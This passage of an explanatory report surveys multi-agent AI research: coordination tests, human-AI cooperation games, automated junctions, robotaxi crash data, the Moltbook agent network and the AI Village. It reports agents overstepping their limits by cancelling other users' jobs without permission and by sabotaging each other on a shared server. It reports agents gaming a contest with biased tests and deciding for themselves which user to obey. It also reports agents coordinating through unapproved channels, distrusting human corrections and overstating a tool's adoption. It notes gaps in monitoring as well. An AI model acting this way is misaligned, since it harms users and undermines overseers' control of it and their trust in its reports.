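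Group bookings often failed because the agent placing the order had not yet seen the user's request. The request had nearly always been sent to that agent, but the agent had seen it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs. When failed Opus 5 runs were repeated with a technical check that blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they were repeated without the check.

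These scores measure how well a group did overall, not how well it treated each person. In the budget task, agents running on OpenAI and Alibaba models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs without it. Opus 5 agents never interfered in this way.

With the remedies, separate agents can do as well as one, but the comparison favors the teams. They received extra instructions, such as a rule to offer urgent clinic patients only same-day visits, while the single agent they outscored had only the original instructions. How well the remedies worked also depended on the environment. Letting only a lead place the order did almost nothing for group bookings, although a lead helped a great deal with the computing budget. An owner who controls a closed environment can appoint a lead, set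 priorities or replace the whole team with one agent.

### Facts that never reach the group

Agents may fail to combine what they know even when they share a goal and have time to talk. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as job candidates or properties. The facts that all four knew pointed to the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that, when pooled, favoured the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted, in 400 runs per model.

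Groups running on Mythos 5, the best model in the test, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the difficulty of the decision doesn't explain the groups' errors.

The test measured accuracy, and a bad property purchase isn't a safety failure. But a group that ignored a private fact about a faulty machine or a fraudulent payment could cause harm even if none of its members meant to.

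Making agents trust each other more would not be a safe solution. In a related test, an agent chose routes using reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Agents need to listen to a lone dissenter with good evidence without believing everyone who disagrees, and the best model was better at both.

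### Three copies with incompatible orders

Anthropic tested open conflict by giving three copies of one model access to the same server. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs for each model.

All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of the server, wrote programs that kept shutting down each other's work, and disguised their own software so that the others would leave it alone. Each agent had an ordinary programming task that would have been harmless if it had been the only agent there, and nobody had told any of them to attack anyone.

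Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent winning by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many truces across the models, agents apologised, removed their hostile code and asked a person to step in.

This is the best evidence that newer models can overcome such conflicts, but the 98% describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and making peace. A more capable agent can also do more damage before it reconsiders. On a real server, four hours of sabotage might cost a company a lot of money, even if the agents later apologised.

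A truce may also fail to give users what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language made the program run best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem fair but favour Rust. It won, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The agents resolved the conflict peacefully, but they decided for themselves which user to obey, when a corrigible group would have left that decision to a person.

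The owner of a closed environment could prevent this particular conflict by not giving agents contradictory instructions, although in a large company three departments might each send an agent to the same server with conflicting instructions. Anthropic says it based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use.

### Human organisations have the same faults

People also leave problems for others to deal with. Srinivasan and colleagues trace the idea of diffusion of responsibility to a 1968 study of bystanders in emergencies by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, and cite Diane Vaughan's research on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Human groups also fail at decisions when the relevant facts are scattered among their members, because their discussions tend to return to what everyone already knows.

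Adding people to a group of agents would therefore not automatically make it safer. A person who approves one part of a program may be just as likely as an agent to assume that somebody else has tested the whole. None of these experiments included a mixed team or a human team doing the same task, so they measure the harm from dividing work among agents but not the effect of leaving people out.

Human organisations have some protections that agents mostly lack. Anthropic points out that people have reputations to lose, courts to appeal to and colleagues who remember how they behaved. But agents are much easier to reorganise. A company can appoint a safety lead in a thousand teams by editing a prompt, then run the same task thirty times to see whether it helped.

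## What agents need in order to deal safely with people

A company can reorganise its agents by editing a prompt, but it cannot control the people they meet that way. People follow unwritten conventions, such as how to pass someone in a corridor. They vary, so what works with one person may fail with the next. They also change their behaviour once they learn what a machine tends to do.

### Passing in a corridor

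Suppose two walkers meet head-on, and each steps to their own left or right. They pass if both choose left or both choose right, and otherwise they bump into each other. Two copies of a learning algorithm that train together on this game will settle on one side and then always pass, because each success makes both more likely to choose that side again. Both sides work equally well, so which one they learn depends on chance.

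If a copy that always goes right meets a person who goes right with probability *q*, they pass with probability *q*. With someone who picks a side at random, that is half the time. A strong local custom doesn't improve the average. Half of all training runs produce an agent that goes left, so the average chance of passing is

½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½,

whatever *q* is. In a town where 90% of people keep right, half the agents would pass people 90% of the time and the other half 10%. Every one of them would have a perfect record with its own copy.

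An agent can do better by watching the person. If a person always keeps to the same side, an agent that repeats the person's last move will bump into them at most once. But the person may be adjusting too, and if both switch sides after every bump, they never get past each other. If each switches with probability ½, they have an even chance of passing on the next attempt. A good rule therefore has to work with people who adapt and people who don't.

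### Cooking with a stranger

Researchers often study this problem with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score and try to make and serve as many onion soups as they can. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues trained some agents only with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents. They also recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, built a model of human play from half of those games, and trained other agents to play alongside that model.

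The agents trained with other agents did very well together but much worse when paired with a second model of human play, built from the other half of the games. In a test with 60 people, the agents trained on human data scored higher than the alternatives in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. The difference was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people worked out what the agents were doing and adapted.

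In a cooking game with a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained with others like themselves usually relied on everyone moving in the same direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, during a given part of the task. People had no preferred direction, so they kept colliding with the agent until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the agent used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other. A team's score doesn't show which member is adapting. In a game the person only loses a few seconds, but someone who has to get out of the way of a heavy machine is in more danger than the machine is.

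Carroll and colleagues point out that success at games like Go was a poor guide to how well agents would work with people. When an agent is trying to win, a rival's mistake can only help it, but a partner's unexpected move can ruin a plan that relied on the partner acting differently. In one of their examples, the agent takes a route that would earn 8 points if its partner played perfectly, but the partner doesn't and they earn only 1.

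*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) looked at situations in the ring-shaped kitchen where the right move depends on the partner's convention. Agents that learned by playing with copies of themselves adopted a convention that suited 50% of these situations, the same figure as in the corridor. In a test of four agents with 25 people, only the agent trained on several conventions beat the average score of people paired with an expert human.

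Training in many different kitchens also seems to help. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a pool of partners in randomly generated kitchens. They kept versions from early, middle and late in training, so the pool included some partners that cooked badly. They then trained a new agent to work with all of these partners and to predict what would happen next in the kitchen, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner.

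The new agent was tested with 73 people in two kitchens it had never seen. It scored higher than five rival agents, four of which had trained in those kitchens. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. Its training included no human play, so a sufficiently varied set of artificial partners can replace some of the human data that earlier agents needed.

These games leave out some of what makes real encounters difficult. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), another study that tested agents with people, limited how often its agents could act so that they were no faster than a human player. This made the game fair, but a machine outside the laboratory may move before the person next to it understands what it is doing.

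### Programs written for strangers

Language-model agents have recently made rapid progress on a related test. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave several models two hours to write a program that would play well with partners it had never met. The models could test their drafts only against themselves. The finished programs ran without a language model, so the players were fixed-rule controllers that the agents had written.

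The table gives scores from a newer version of the cooking game, in a kitchen where partners have to establish a convention as they play. Scores can be negative because serving the wrong dish loses points.

| How the player was made | Score with its own copy | Score with a player from a separate run |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm trained with copies | 194 | −30 |
| Learning algorithm trained with varied partners | 95 | 23 |
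| Claude Opus 5 | 209 | 120 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 214 | 177 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 214 | 202 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 231 | 218 |

For Opus 5 and Astra, the gap between copies and strangers was much smaller in the other five kitchens.

When Chirra and colleagues asked models to write programs that would score as high as possible with a copy of themselves, the more capable models produced programs with a larger gap between their scores with copies and with strangers. Stronger models were better at whichever task they received, but that did not automatically make them better partners, so a developer who wants an agent that works well with strangers has to ask for one and test for it.

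A written description of people's conventions can also help. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints. Keen players often agree beforehand what each kind of hint means. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.9 points out of 25 when paired with a bot that follows one popular set of conventions. When the model was given a description of those conventions, its programs averaged 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. The same description made no consistent difference with two other bots, which had learned from records of human games. Such instructions help with people who follow the conventions described, and someone has to know which conventions those people follow.

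No people took part in these tests, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of safe coordination with people in real settings. The unfamiliar partners in the cooking game also came from the same model or from others with much the same training data, which probably makes them easier to predict than a person.

### What human drivers cost an automated junction

Road junctions give a rough measure of what an automated system loses by admitting people. Dresner and Stone (2007), in *Sharing the Road*, simulated a junction where automated cars book their crossings in advance and all the software follows fixed rules.

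The junction's computer divides the crossing into a grid of 24 by 24 tiles. An approaching car sends a request describing how it will cross. The computer simulates the trip to find which tiles the car would occupy at each moment. If they are all free, it reserves them, much as a warehouse planner reserves squares for robots. If any is taken, it rejects the request, and the car sends another later. Cars can pass through gaps in the crossing traffic with almost no delay, and the junction can handle several times as many cars as ordinary traffic lights can.

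A human driver can't reach a junction within a fraction of a second of a reserved time, so the mixed version keeps the traffic lights. While a lane has a green light, the computer blocks every tile that a car from that lane could use, even if no human driver is coming. Automated cars may cross on red if they can reserve other tiles. When many drivers are human, all the lanes from one direction turn green together, which leaves little room for other cars. When fewer than 10% of drivers are human, the lights can turn green for one lane at a time, which frees much more of the junction.

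Most of the time savings come after that change, so delays fall only slightly as the first nine tenths of drivers switch to automated cars, and then drop sharply. Even a few human drivers greatly reduce the number of cars an intersection can handle. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) reports further simulations with traffic set near the most that each version could manage. The version with 5% human drivers received only a third as many cars as the fully automated one.

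Queues help explain why a small share of human drivers has such a large effect. A human driver waiting at a red light also holds up the automated cars behind. If 5% of drivers are human, a queue of ten cars has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of containing at least one human driver.

The human drivers lose out as well. Only one lane turns green at a time, so they have to wait through every other lane's turn. When they made up 5% of traffic, they waited much longer than the automated cars, and on quiet roads they waited longer than they would have at ordinary lights.

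More recent simulations that use learning algorithms don't show the same pattern. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) reports an average delay of 16 to 26 seconds with a mix of human and automated vehicles, compared with 47 seconds with human drivers and traffic lights. *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025) found the lowest total delay when only 20% of cars were automated, though results varied a lot between runs and the number of cars getting through hardly changed from one mix to another.

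Learned control gives up the guarantee of a safe crossing. In the first of those simulations, the rate of conflicts between vehicles was 16% to 24% when 40% to 50% of vehicles were automated. A conflict isn't necessarily a crash, but a reservation system aims to allow no conflicts. In Dresner and Stone's design, human drivers reduce efficiency largely because the system guarantees a safe crossing to drivers whose movements the computer can't control.

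### When a car stops in the middle

The tight spacing that makes an all-automated junction fast also makes a breakdown more dangerous. Inside the junction, the simulated automated cars did not react to what their sensors detected, because near misses were planned. Dresner and Stone made one car stop dead at a random point and counted how many vehicles were in the crash over the next minute. The table gives the averages for a junction with six lanes in each direction.

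| What the junction's computer did | All cars automated | 5% human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.9 | 49.3 |
| Stopped accepting reservations | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Also warned every car | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The mixed junction had smaller crashes, but it also had a third of the traffic, and its simulated human drivers did not drive blindly into the junction. An operator could get both advantages without human drivers by admitting fewer automated cars, which would widen the gaps between them, and by programming the cars to look before entering. Refusing new reservations made the crashes in the all-automated junction 28 times smaller, a far bigger effect than adding human drivers had.

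That assumes the computer detects the crash at once. For short delays, each second did about as much harm as 20% of the cars missing the warning.

Dresner and Stone calculated that an automated junction that stopped reservations but sent no warning would be safer than today's roads if it had at least 70% fewer accidents, even if each accident today involved only one vehicle. They thought a reduction that large was likely because a US government report had blamed driver error for over 95% of accidents. However, automated drivers make mistakes of their own, and only real driving can show how common those are.

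### Robotaxis on shared streets

Robotaxis now provide that kind of evidence, and it favours the machines, at least in mixed traffic. Waymo's driving software relies heavily on learned components, so these results don't apply only to fixed-rule controllers.

The main independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. It compares robotaxis' and human drivers' crashes per mile driven, taking robotaxi crashes from reports that companies must file with the federal government and human drivers' crashes from state police records. Because companies and ordinary drivers report crashes under different rules, the comparison covers only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

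Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Crashes causing injury were 81% less common. The study covers nearly 50 million miles in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin between 2021 and 2024, so the Waymo figure is based on only about 64 crashes. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the cars were safer "on a limited scale".

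The results varied between cities. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, and suggests that inconsistent rules on which crashes are reportable may explain some of the difference. Lewinsky reports in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* that Austin was an exception to the good results. There were so few crashes in total that a handful more or fewer could change one city's result considerably.

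Waymo's own figures are more recent and cover 271 million miles up to June 2026. The company calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). It also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 instead of 58. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo has an obvious interest in these numbers, but they show a difference in the same direction as the institute's.

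An earlier set of Waymo figures, up to December 2025, breaks down the injury crashes by type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 66 | 5 |
| With a cyclist | 46 | 7 |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 262 | 10 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 102 | 57 |

Waymo's cars did very well with pedestrians and cyclists, who are among the least predictable people on the road. The smallest improvement was in rear-end crashes, yet the IIHS study found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. In most of the remaining rear-end crashes, someone else probably drove into the back of the Waymo, but this is only an inference because the two sources count different kinds of crash.

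Those drivers may have been looking at their phones. But a robotaxi that brakes where most people would keep going would produce the same pattern, which would be the corridor problem at higher speed. This would be true even if the law always blamed the car behind.

These figures show that replacing some human drivers with agents can make a mixed environment safer. They don't compare mixed traffic with closed traffic, since the robotaxis and the human drivers were on the same streets. A road with only robotaxis might be safer still, or it might have fewer but much larger crashes, as in the simulated junction.

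Crash rates also leave out faults that stop many cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked the road. Waymo suspended its service in the city. It later explained that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send staff a request to confirm, and that a surge in these requests had created a backlog. People on the street could see what was wrong but had no way to get the cars moving.

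### Whether people take advantage

People may learn to take advantage of an agent that always gives way. The review by Tsvetkova and colleagues reports that people would design a machine to be more cooperative than they are themselves, and that small groups are more likely than individuals to bully a robot. In a 2021 study by Karpus and colleagues, people playing one-off games expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person, but they cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it.

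Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, tested whether talking changes this. In their laboratory, 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against GPT-5.2. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, that player earned 37 and the other got nothing. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so the expected length of a game was five rounds.

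Without communication, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. A single chat before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85%. When they chatted before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points less with another person than with the AI, although the difference was no longer statistically clear in the last three of the seven games. No pairs of people played without communicating, so the experiment can't show whether the 49% was low because the partner was a machine.

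These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because GPT-5.2 was hard to exploit. Against a partner that always cooperates, betraying in every round earns an average of 5 × 37 = 185 points, compared with 150 for cooperating. The same strategy earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 if the partner never forgives. GPT-5.2 rarely betrayed anyone first, but once betrayed it retaliated for longer than people did, which no partner can do in a one-off game.

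People also seemed to trust the AI more than they trusted each other. When players could chat before every round, the most common strategy against a human partner was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move and was used by about 40% of people. Nobody used it against the AI, where the most common strategy was to always cooperate. The two strategies are hard to tell apart because cooperation rarely broke down. If the difference is real, it is a risk as well as a benefit, because an agent that has learned to betray can easily exploit someone who always cooperates.

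People may care less about a partner's identity in larger groups. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had 236 people play a game in groups of four, each with three people and a bot that followed a fixed rule. Each round, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally, so each token contributed returned 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.375 to the contributor.

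Some participants read that the fourth player was a person, and others that it was an AI. This made no detectable difference to how much they gave, and Mutzner and colleagues could rule out an average effect of more than 5 tokens. People's contributions depended mainly on how much they and the group had given in the previous round.

But players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell whether the bot was giving everything or nothing. People can hardly single out a machine for worse treatment if they can't see what it does. The finding may carry over to large anonymous groups, but it is weak evidence of how a pedestrian would treat a driverless car.

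That encounter is closer to the one-off games in which people exploited machines, because it is brief, usually silent, and between two parties who may never meet again. Retaliation protected GPT-5.2, but a robotaxi must never retaliate against someone who steps in front of it. It can signal what it is about to do, which might provide some of the benefit of a chat, though none of these experiments tested that.

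### How much of the problem separation removes

In a closed environment, the owner can set one rule for every agent, such as always going right. No passer-by can exploit an agent that gives way, and junctions no longer need traffic lights. These are large simplifications, but they all concern how to behave around people. Agents also need to know what people want, and separating them from people reduces that need much less.

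*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from the cooking game. Onion soup is the quickest way to score points in one kitchen, so agents trained for a high score make only onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts making tomato soup instead, the agent spoils the soup. Keeping the person out of the kitchen would end the clash, but if they were a customer, they would still get onion soup.

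Even at a junction without human drivers, agents have to take people's wishes into account. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) discusses a version of Dresner and Stone's system that auctions the reservations, so that cars whose occupants care more about their time get priority. The reservation rules can prevent collisions without anyone knowing what the passengers want, but they can't settle whether a commuter who bids high should go ahead of someone who is late for a hospital appointment and can't afford to match the bid.

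Separating agents from people helps more when people can state fully in advance what they want. A grocery order is a list of items, so the robots on Ocado's grid only need to bring the right bins without hitting each other, and separation removes most of the difficulty. For an agent that negotiates a contract or chooses shoes, most of the job is understanding the client, and separation makes it harder to ask the client questions.

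Separation could also make agents worse at dealing with people. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that trained together at Hanabi and came to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was safe to play, which no person would have guessed. Language-model agents start out with human language and habits, so they may drift less, but none of these studies followed agents that had worked only with one another for months. Such agents would still have to take instructions from people and report back to them, and a private convention could cause either side to misunderstand the other.

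## How all-AI platforms leak, and why their failures can go unseen

Agents that deal only with one another still have owners, who instruct them, give them access to files and collect what they earn. A digital environment can therefore stay connected to people even if people aren't supposed to take part. The best-studied example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in late January 2026. It resembles Reddit, except that agents post, comment and vote while people watch. The agents use language models and typically run on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent every few hours to read the site and decide whether to post.

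### Instructions, data, money and impostors

Owners write the files that set an agent's personality, interests and posting habits, and many keep adjusting them. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 owners whose agents' posts stood out from those of other agents. Fifty had changed their agent's setup, and about two thirds made changes at least once a week. Owners of less distinctive agents may be less involved. Moltbook also gave agents its own instructions, including suggested topics such as something they had "helped your human with today". The phrase "my human", which spread widely on the site, came from those instructions.

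An agent that posts on Moltbook may also handle its owner's documents and spreadsheets, so its posts can reveal the owner's data. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, matched 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter accounts and used a language model to look for disclosures in the agents' posts. In the platform's first week, 34.6% of the agents revealed personal information about their owners that wasn't in the agents' public profiles. The disclosures ranged from the owners' jobs to their health and financial problems.

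The agents also resembled their owners slightly. For example, people who tweeted more about cryptocurrency tended to have agents that posted more about it. The strongest of the 43 correlations that Luo and colleagues measured was 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation between agents. An effect that small is easy to detect across 10,659 owner-agent pairs but nearly impossible to see in a single pair. It is consistent with *Form Without Function* (2026), which found only a 1.9% overlap between owners' topics and their agents' topics. An owner's public interests are thus a poor guide to what the agent will talk about, but the agent can still reveal the owner's private information.

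The platform itself leaked far more. Days after the launch, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz, browsing the site as ordinary visitors, found that anyone on the internet could read and change its database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database held about 35,000 email addresses, the credentials for every agent's account and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of those conversations contained keys to accounts with other companies, such as OpenAI. Moltbook's team fixed the problem within about three hours of Wiz's first message.

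Harm could also have spread from the site to its agents' owners. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* that many agents had access to their owners' files, passwords and online services. An agent that followed instructions in a malicious post could therefore have done damage outside the site. None of these studies measured how often that happened.

Money also connected Moltbook to the outside world. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, collected 2.19 million posts from the site's first 61 days, about 93% of the total, and found that 62.8% of them weren't conversation. Most of these were short lines of code claiming units of a digital token. Owners who linked a cryptocurrency wallet could then move the tokens off the site. On 9 February, the busiest day, such posts made up 96% of the total. Tomašev and colleagues had suggested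 giving agents their own currency as insulation, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. Outside developers, rather than the people running Moltbook, gave its agents a currency that lacked those controls.

Finally, people could pose as agents, because Moltbook at first had no way to check who was posting. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that on 31 January somebody used an agent account to publish 4,999 posts in one minute, calling for "No more humans". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, shared a post in which an agent apparently wanted private spaces where people couldn't watch. According to Business Today (2026), MIT Technology Review later found that a person had written it.

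Moltbook then added a test meant to admit only AI, but 10a Labs says people could get past it by hand or with the help of a language model. Moltbook also briefly suspended eudaemon_0, an account that had averaged a comment every two and a half minutes over eleven days. Nearly half of its comments came less than five seconds after the previous one, and *Autoreflection* (2026) concludes that this timing strongly suggests automation.

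### How much of the activity came from people

Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents, but Wiz found only about 17,000 owners behind them, an average of about 88 agents each. Only 20,894 of the agents had posted by 2 February, according to Luo and colleagues. These figures don't show how often the owners intervened.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to tell from the timing of posts whether a person had prompted them. An agent left to its schedule should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person can prompt it at any time. Li measured unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of an account's intervals by their mean. Intervals of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours give about 0.2, while intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same mean, give about 1.3.

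Li applied this measure to 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in the first two weeks. Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The other 29.9% were unclear.

The first figure is probably too low. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and, with nobody prompting it, posts with probability *p* each time. In the long run, its unevenness is

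√(1 − *p*).

This is below 0.5 only if *p* is above 0.75. An agent that posts one time in five scores about 0.89 and falls in the unclear group. The second figure may be too high, because an agent on a computer that its owner often switches off could score above 1 without anyone prompting it. Li also had to leave out the 82% of accounts with fewer than five posts, and had no accounts of known type to test the method on.

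The main check on the method came when Moltbook went offline for 44 hours after the data exposure, and owners then had to reconnect their agents. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were running those accounts. But elsewhere in the paper, Li writes that the regular agents returned first because they didn't need reconnecting, and the two claims can't both be right. If every owner had to reconnect, the order of return mostly shows which owners were paying attention.

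Li also traced six themes that had made headlines, such as claims of consciousness and a lobster-themed religion, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Li could use timing to classify the first account for only four of the six themes. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, there is about a 51% chance that four accounts chosen at random would include no autonomous ones.

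These measurements show that people produced some of Moltbook's activity, but not what share. Descriptions of the site still conflict. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, call it "exclusively populated by AI agents". An AI company executive quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) said that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". The first description ignores the human impostors, and the second is hard to reconcile with an account whose comments often came less than five seconds apart.

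"All-AI" described who was supposed to post on Moltbook. To judge how closed the site was, one would also need to know who could change the agents' instructions, what private data the agents held and how money could leave. If people wrote an unknown share of the posts, the site is also poor evidence of how agents behave when left alone.

### Who notices a failure

A person who is hurt or overcharged in a mixed environment can complain, whereas the first sign of a failure in a closed one may be a number that someone has to be monitoring. The table lists some likely signs and who could read them.

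| Failure | Where people take part | Where only agents take part |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The injured person or a witness reports it | A machine stops reporting its position, which control-room staff can see |
| High prices | A buyer who knows of a cheaper seller complains | The price stays far above cost, which only somebody who knows the cost can judge |
| Blocked service | People who are waiting call for help | A queue grows or requests fail, which the system's engineers can see |
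| Overused resource | Other users run short | Usage or spending rises, which whoever pays the bill can see |
| Leaked personal data | The person recognises their own details | Unusual access appears in the records, which the operator can check |
| False claim | Somebody who knows the facts objects | The agents' records may all agree, so a person has to compare them with an outside source |

Complaints can reveal problems that nobody predicted, whereas a metric helps only if someone chose to record it and knows what a normal value looks like. When Anthropic's agents sent 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted, a chart of requests would have shown the problem at once, but someone watching only accepted jobs might have thought it was a quiet day. Complaints are still far from reliable. Buyers facing two colluding shops may not know they are overpaying, and some Amazon workers felt discouraged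 from reporting injuries.

People outside a closed environment also complain eventually, if its failures reach them. A shopper whose groceries don't arrive will tell Ocado, even though shoppers have no access to the warehouse grid. A failure can stay hidden for much longer if its effects are slow to reach anyone outside, or are spread across so many people that nobody thinks them worth reporting.

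Moltbook's posts deteriorated in this way. Lai and colleagues measured how varied each agent's posts were within a week, on a scale where identical posts score 0 and two unrelated posts by different Reddit users score about 0.89. Among accounts followed for eight weeks, agents averaged 0.49 and Reddit users 0.79. The agents' score also fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks, while Reddit users' scores didn't fall. The repetition didn't injure or overcharge anyone. Many owners noticed it, but noticing a problem does little good if the person who notices has no reason to fix it. One owner said he "didn't really care too much" what his agent wrote as long as it earned points and avoided the spam filter.

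The data exposure affected people much more directly, yet outsiders found it. Wiz's researchers were able to find it because the site was open to visitors, and another security researcher found the same fault independently. If the platform had really shut people out, outsiders would have had fewer chances to discover the fault.

Anderson reports that, also in 2026, agents meant to work separately were found coordinating through channels nobody had approved. Developers' published safety reports could give little warning of such behaviour because, as of Anderson's August 2026 review, they still contained almost no multi-agent evaluations.

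### What complete records can and cannot do

A closed digital environment can still be much easier to study than a street. Nobody can rerun the night of San Francisco's power cut with the same drivers and pedestrians, but the operator of a closed environment can store every message and action, restart the system from an earlier point and change one thing to see what happens. Paliskara and colleagues did something similar when they repeated failed group bookings with an added check, and many of the bookings then succeeded. Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so a replay may not reproduce the original failure, but an operator can repeat the replay a hundred times and count how often the failure recurs.

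This advantage depends on recording the right things. Ayan had nearly all of Moltbook's posts but couldn't tell which agents were autonomous, because the site didn't verify autonomy. The site also didn't record whether an owner had drafted a post. Even a complete log of activity on a platform can omit the conversation on someone's laptop that caused it.

In the AI Village, run by the research initiative AI Digest, language-model agents from several companies work towards shared goals, such as raising money for charity, using their own computers and a group chat. The project began with four agents working two hours a day and, more than a year later, has 27 working eight hours a day. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* is Kozobarich's account of following the project as an outside observer. It is closer to fieldwork than to an experiment, so readers can't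 infer from it how common each failure is, but it describes problems that a short test would probably miss.

Many of these problems involve memory. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its notes, and it condenses the notes when they grow too long. It tends to leave out its doubts, so in a later session it may treat a guess as fact. The agents also write guides and histories that they rarely consult, even though they can search the Village's records.

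Records didn't always settle arguments either. During a game with secret saboteurs, one agent announced in the group chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped messages, but some agents still doubted them, and the one that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information. Another time, the agents spent a day looking for a document they had made up. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents thought they were being deceived, and one later wrote a history praising the group for trusting its "collective experience over official pronouncements".

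People can read the same records with more detachment, but twenty-seven agents each working eight hours produce 216 hours of activity a day. Software can search all of it, but only if somebody knows what to search for. Anderson knows of no current monitoring scheme that examines more than one agent's record at a time, so problems that appear only when several records are combined are easy to miss.

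Reading a platform's posts by hand can explain oddities in its overall statistics. On Moltbook, 72% of posts had no comments, and post lengths fell into two separate clusters. Ayan explained both by reading the most common posts, which had always been public, and finding that most were token claims that nobody was expected to answer.

A false claim from the AI Village would have been harder to catch. The agents built a tool for checking whether people qualified for benefits and offered it to charities. One, Heifer International, sent a polite rejection that was probably automated. The agents took this as evidence that the tool was useful and saved that conclusion in their notes. By the end of the project, they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million people. The rejection and the later claims were both available to compare, but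 the people who would have recognised the mistake immediately worked at Heifer and had no reason to read the agents' messages.

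## Limits, stops and human supervision

Noticing a failure helps only if something can contain it before it spreads. Automatic limits can contain it without waiting for a person, while slower methods depend on someone understanding what has gone wrong.

### Price bands for single shares

After the 2010 flash crash, US exchanges devised a circuit breaker for individual shares called limit up-limit down. According to the SEC, it replaced an earlier trial scheme in April 2013. It became permanent in 2019 and applies equally to people, fixed-rule programs and learning algorithms.

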